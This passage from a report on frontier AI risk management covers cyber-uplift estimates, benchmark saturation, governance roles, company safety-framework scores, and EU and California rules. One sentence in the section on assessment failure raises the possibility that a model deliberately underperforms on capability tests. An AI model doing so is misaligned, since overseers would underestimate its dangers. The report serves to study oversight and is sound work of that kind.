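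For ransomware against smaller businesses, the simulated experts' estimates give a most likely loss of about $103 million a year with October 2025 AI, and about $196 million with AI that solves every task. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 90% of the simulated results between $9 million and $1.7 billion in the first case, and between $30 million and $2.9 billion in the second. Comparing these figures with the $102 million baseline doesn't show how much difference AI makes, because the baseline comes from multiplying single best guesses, and the peak of a lopsided range can lie well below its average.

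Human experts expected far larger increases in the same scenario, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when factors are multiplied, so if two factors are each 70% too low, their product is 91% too low. Eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates of uplift, so the study may well estimate less risk than human experts would.

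Another weakness is that neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, even though the scenario with the most uplift, email fraud, depends on it. The simulated experts had to infer that ability from an AI model's success at technical puzzles.

The study also covers only half of the SaferAI framework's mechanism. It estimates how risk rises with a KRI but not how far any KCI would reduce it, because the researchers assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's abilities. They made this assumption because determined users could still get round the safeguards of leading models. They also left out improvements in victims' defences and did not attempt to cover all cybercrime, so a company could not use the results to decide whether it was within a tolerance for cyber risk as a whole. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the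 estimates to compare risks and set priorities.

### When a model outgrows the test

The fictional Cybench rule shows how quickly a KRI can become outdated. When Campos and colleagues wrote it in February 2025, a leading model scored about 20%. Murray and colleagues report that by that autumn Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 60%, enough to trigger the rule. The best BountyBench score they used was 12.5%. These scores are now more than a year old, and AI has advanced so quickly since then that leading models may well score at or near the top of both benchmarks.

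A benchmark is saturated when models score close to the maximum, either because they have become more capable or because their developers trained them on the test material. Murray and colleagues accept only unsaturated benchmarks as KRIs, because when two models both score 100%, one may still be far more dangerous than the other. A company whose highest KRI threshold was 90% would know that its strongest safeguards were needed, but not whether they were still enough for its next model.

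The company can switch to a harder benchmark, but experts would then have to estimate again how its tasks relate to the number of attackers, the chance of success and every other factor. A single scenario can take human experts up to a month of part-time work, so the new benchmark could be close to saturation soon after they finish. This delay is the practical reason to use simulated experts, even though they tend to give lower estimates.

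### Are the numbers too precise?

Touzet and colleagues favour putting numbers on risk, but warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones. They add that numerical estimates are not necessarily more accurate than verbal ones, and depend just as much on their assumptions. For example, attackers learn from their failures, so an analyst who assumes the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first will underestimate the chance that one eventually does.

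Murray and colleagues argue, however, that numerical estimates are easier to prove wrong. If a company says that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, almost any outcome would be consistent with that claim. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and annual damage barely changes, it has a clear reason to revisit its estimates. Even then, the company may struggle to learn what was wrong with them, because AI and cybercrime are both changing and it is difficult to tell how much one affects the other.

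Numerical estimates also show disagreements that would be hidden if experts all wrote "significant". In the cyber study, the human experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities, though this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The researchers still learned which questions most need better evidence.

This is a good argument for making estimates, but a weaker one for basing safeguards on them, because a KCI threshold depends on the size of the estimate. Suppose the harm with AI in the worked example could range from $12 million to $60 million. With a tolerance of $15 million, the company would need no safeguards at the low end and would have to block 90% of the added harm at the high end. The range in the ransomware scenario is far wider. A cautious company could plan for the high end, but it would then be choosing how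 to act without knowing the risk, and it should say so when it states its tolerance.

Other industries depend less on risk estimates. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers cannot yet offer strong guarantees because their models emerge from training rather than being designed part by part. If an AI risk estimate is wrong, developers therefore have weaker safeguards to rely on than a reactor's operators would.

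### The chance that the assessment itself fails

Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer, who wrote the April 2025 MIRI paper in a personal capacity, think companies should also estimate how likely their own frameworks are to fail. A company would state the chance that it overlooks a dangerous ability, that its tests fail to detect one, or that it lacks an adequate safeguard. It would then estimate the total remaining risk. If it was unsure, it would still give a number, even a guess, and improve it later.

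A small chance that tests missed a danger can add more risk than all the dangers the company has measured. Suppose its tests suggest a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe, and it tolerates at most 1%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability, in which case the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 20%. The overall chance is then about 1.5%, which exceeds the limit, and about two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the tests missed something.

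Murray and colleagues largely agree. Their estimates assume that tests measure a model's abilities accurately. If testers try too little to bring out what a model can do, or if the model deliberately performs badly, the estimates for every scenario will be too low. Murray and colleagues have not yet included this uncertainty in their calculations, but they expect it to outweigh any other once it is included. The company would have little evidence for a figure like the 5%, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the chance is zero.

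Collman, Rogero and Brewer think that if anyone builds an AI system far more capable than humans while our understanding of AI remains at today's level, disaster is the most likely outcome, and that no one needs a detailed formal assessment to see this. They ask for numbers mainly so that companies that disagree will have to show their reasoning, which they predict would not stand up to scrutiny. They also suspect that companies avoid publishing such estimates because honest ones would discourage investors and alarm policymakers. If so, better estimation methods will not be enough, because a company with that incentive is unlikely to publish an alarming figure unless someone forces it to.

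## Who owns, challenges and audits risk at AI companies

A company that estimates its risk also needs people who will act on an unfavorable estimate. Campos and colleagues therefore end the SaferAI framework with a part on governance, which they sum up as "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done". They divide the work so that nobody checks their own decisions.

### Four roles and one launch

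Risk owners are senior managers who are each responsible for a particular risk and make the decisions about it. A chief risk officer runs the risk management process and challenges the owners' decisions, but owns no risk. Campos and colleagues insist on this separation because deadlines and performance targets put pressure on the managers who decide, and a chief risk officer who helped make the decisions would be under the same pressure.

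Internal auditors test whether the process and the safeguards work. They report to a committee of the board, which makes it harder for the managers they criticise to silence them. External auditors bring technical skills that internal auditors may lack. The board oversees senior management and is supposed to take a longer view than managers do.

Everyone works from a risk register, a continuously updated list of the company's risks. The invented company in the earlier worked example would accept $15 million a year of harm from one type of cyberattack. Its register entry, with the fields that Campos and colleagues suggest, might look like this before a launch:

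| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk owner | Head of the coding product |
| Risk before safeguards | $21.6 million a year |
| Risk after safeguards | $14.6 million a year |
| KRI | Score on a set of hacking tasks (threshold reached) |
| KCI | Safeguards block 60% of the harm that AI adds |
| Link between KRI and KCI | At this score, safeguards must block at least 57% |
| Action plan | Launch on 1 June, then retest the safeguards every month |

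The risk owner sees 60% against a requirement of 57% and decides to launch. The chief risk officer asks how the team measured the 60% and learns that the testers never let the model use outside tools, which customers will let it use. A new test gives 45%, which leaves $16.4 million of harm and exceeds the limit. She cannot cancel the launch, but the owner must either postpone it or override a written objection that the board will read. He decides to postpone the launch.

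Three weeks later the team has improved the safeguards and reports 62%. An internal auditor finds in the test records that the team threw out some successful attacks as invalid. Including them lowers the figure to 58%, and an outside security firm gets about the same result. The model is now within the limit by roughly $130,000 a year. The board's risk committee asks why the company would run so close to its own limit, and the chief executive agrees to release the model to a small group of customers first.

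If the head of the coding product had also been the chief risk officer, nobody would have had much reason to question the 60%. The arrangement still depends on the owner caring more about the board's disapproval than about missing a launch date. It also depends, as it did at the banks in 2008, on bad news reaching senior management. Campos and colleagues warn that each layer of management tends to pass on good news and filter out the rest, so they want staff to be able to report problems anonymously.

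### What twelve companies have put in writing

Murray claimed in his essay that named risk owners were not standard practice at AI companies, and he later helped to test the claim. In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Murray and four SaferAI colleagues published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which they later revised. They turned the SaferAI framework into 65 weighted criteria and scored twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each. They read only the companies' safety frameworks, and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will".

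Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted, for each criterion, the best provision written by any of the twelve companies would score 54%.

The gap between typical and best scores was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best provisions combined would score 75%. In risk analysis, which includes setting a risk tolerance, even the best provisions combined would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because banks and airlines worked out long ago how to run a risk committee, so AI companies only have to adopt the practice, whereas good methods of analysing frontier AI risk may not exist yet. Their explanation fits Murray's case for using established risk management.

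| Governance provision | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk owners | Microsoft, 75% | Nine score 25% or less |
| Management risk committee | G42, 90% | Median of 0% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight score 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven score 0% |
| External audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic scores 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine score 10% or less |

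Only Microsoft clearly gave named executives responsibility for risks, so Murray's claim holds for what companies publish. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but they said much less about who may object.

No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. xAI came fairly close to specifying a severity, with a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company gave a probability it would accept.

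### How much weight the scores can bear

The study scores companies' documents, and their conduct may be better or worse. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA all scored zero on internal audit because their safety frameworks give internal auditors no stated part in managing AI risk, but as large listed companies they very probably have such auditors. By contrast, xAI promised to share evaluation results and then, according to Stelling and colleagues, released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them.

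Stelling and colleagues reply that companies should publish these arrangements, and that a low score means the policy, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is reasonable if the policy is meant to reassure outsiders, but it doesn't show that a company with a low score is dangerous.

Companies also score points for having a commitment, whatever its quality. A company can earn credit for a capability threshold set far too high, or for hiring an auditor who knows little about AI. Stelling and colleagues concede this and say that judging quality would require internal documents and evidence on how well safeguards work.

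Another difficulty is that SaferAI scored the companies against its own framework. Stelling and colleagues respond that the framework draws on long practice outside AI, that many of the criteria match practices AI experts supported in an earlier survey, and that they published the quotation and reasoning behind every score. They also call the criteria "aspirational", so a score of 34% should not be read as a failing grade.

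SaferAI also helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third, as disclosed in a footnote to the study. G42's provisions help to set the 75% that Stelling and colleagues treat as evidence of what companies can achieve in governance. Without G42, the best score for a management risk committee would fall from 90% to 25%. Stelling and colleagues observe that companies away from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The 75% is therefore weaker evidence of what Anthropic or OpenAI could achieve than it appears.

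Stelling and colleagues scored Meta (21%) one point above Google DeepMind (20%), but other rankings put Google DeepMind ahead. The website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and Google DeepMind also ranked above Meta in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues explain that those rankings count things such as published safety research, whereas theirs counts explicit commitments, and Meta's policy had firmer ones on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release. This explanation is plausible, but the scoring is too subjective for a one-point lead to mean anything. The broad findings, such as the near absence of risk committees, are much more reliable than the order of the companies.

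### The leading policies in 2026

Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so their figures don't cover the February 2026 rewrite. All three leading developers have published new documents since then.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides on a launch | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Launch Review forum |
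| Challenges the decision | Staff who comment on Risk Reports | Safety Advisory Group | Nobody named |
| Checks from outside | Yearly review of procedure; external review of some Risk Reports | Security audits; other experts at OpenAI's discretion | External parties "as needed" |
| Oversees | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Nobody named |

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, oversees how the company carries out the policy, interprets it and receives reports of violations. Staff can report to another executive instead, and at least one board member receives any complaint about the officer. But the same person still makes the decisions and checks that they follow the policy, a combination Campos and colleagues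 want to prevent.

Anthropic's board and Trust normally receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. They must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. A stronger check is sensible here because a company under competitive pressure would most like to believe this argument.

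OpenAI separates the roles more clearly. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the leadership decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. The weakness is that the leadership may also decide without the group.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The section on responsibility for risk names two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, but no individual risk owners. OpenAI says it now estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. This brings it closer to a proper risk tolerance, but it still doesn't publish what probability of harm it would consider too high.

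It has become harder to tell who oversees risk at Google DeepMind. Its February 2025 policy named three internal councils, which the September 2025 version replaced with an "appropriate governance function". In April 2026 the company added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, found the section thin because it doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google (2026) does state in a separate report on AI responsibility that a Launch Review forum approves model releases, but outsiders still can't tell whether anyone has the power to block one.

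### What the EU and California require

The EU's Code of Practice comes close to the SaferAI scheme. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing independent assurance that it is adequate. But they can adapt these duties to their own structure. The Code includes internal auditors only where a company has them, and calls for outside assurance "as appropriate". Signatories send their full framework to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. OpenAI's 2026 document serves as its summary.

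California's SB 53 requires more disclosure but prescribes less about how companies organize risk management. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their internal governance and use of outside assessors, and that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not require developers to appoint risk owners or commission an independent audit.

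Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty makes promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is hard to break. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written separate documents to satisfy the law. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose and says its *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that go beyond legal requirements, so the fine may not apply to some of the company's more ambitious commitments.

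### Why companies keep their discretion

Anthropic's main reason for loosening its policy is competition. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk.

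OpenAI has a similar clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not rise. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to consider how capable and well protected other public models are.

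The other reason is uncertainty. Google DeepMind says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond today's frontier, so it may wait to choose them until a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid.

Both reasons have some force, but they concern which safeguards a company adopts and when it would stop, and they don't justify leaving out who decides, who may object and who checks. A company that cannot predict next year's safeguards can still name the executive who will choose them, and an internal auditor is just as useful when a rival is reckless. If anything, a company that wants more discretion over its safeguards needs firmer rules about who exercises it. Anthropic's requirement that the board and Trust approve arguments from marginal risk is one such rule, and the other two companies could adopt it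 without restricting their technical choices.

### Checks by outsiders

Murray also co-wrote a 2025 proposal, led by Aidan Homewood, for third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent body examines whether a company is keeping to its own safety framework. Homewood, Murray and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance and give outsiders some assurance. They acknowledge that reviews also cost money, can embarrass a company and may expose its secrets. They set out versions from minimal to comprehensive so that a company can start small.

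Anthropic already commissions a review of this kind about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In 2024, Anthropic reported that during its first year under the policy it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that neither lapse had made its models much less safe, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A procedural reviewer would easily catch the late tests, but one who checked only whether the tests took place would miss the poor technique, which matters more because it can hide a dangerous ability.

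*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a more demanding kind of review. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and would also judge its practices against outside standards. A company could pass a compliance review by faithfully following a weak framework, but it would find this kind of audit harder to pass. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The higher levels require far more access than companies now give, and auditors skilled enough to use it.

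External reviewers provide some scrutiny of Anthropic's Risk Reports by assessing the company's reasoning and publishing their disagreements. The Trust's power to approve the reviewers, and a rule that they may have no financial interest in Anthropic, make it harder for the company to pick a friendly assessor. But a review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment. Most of the models in a Risk Report are already in use by then, so the reviewers can criticise a launch but are rarely in time to prevent one.
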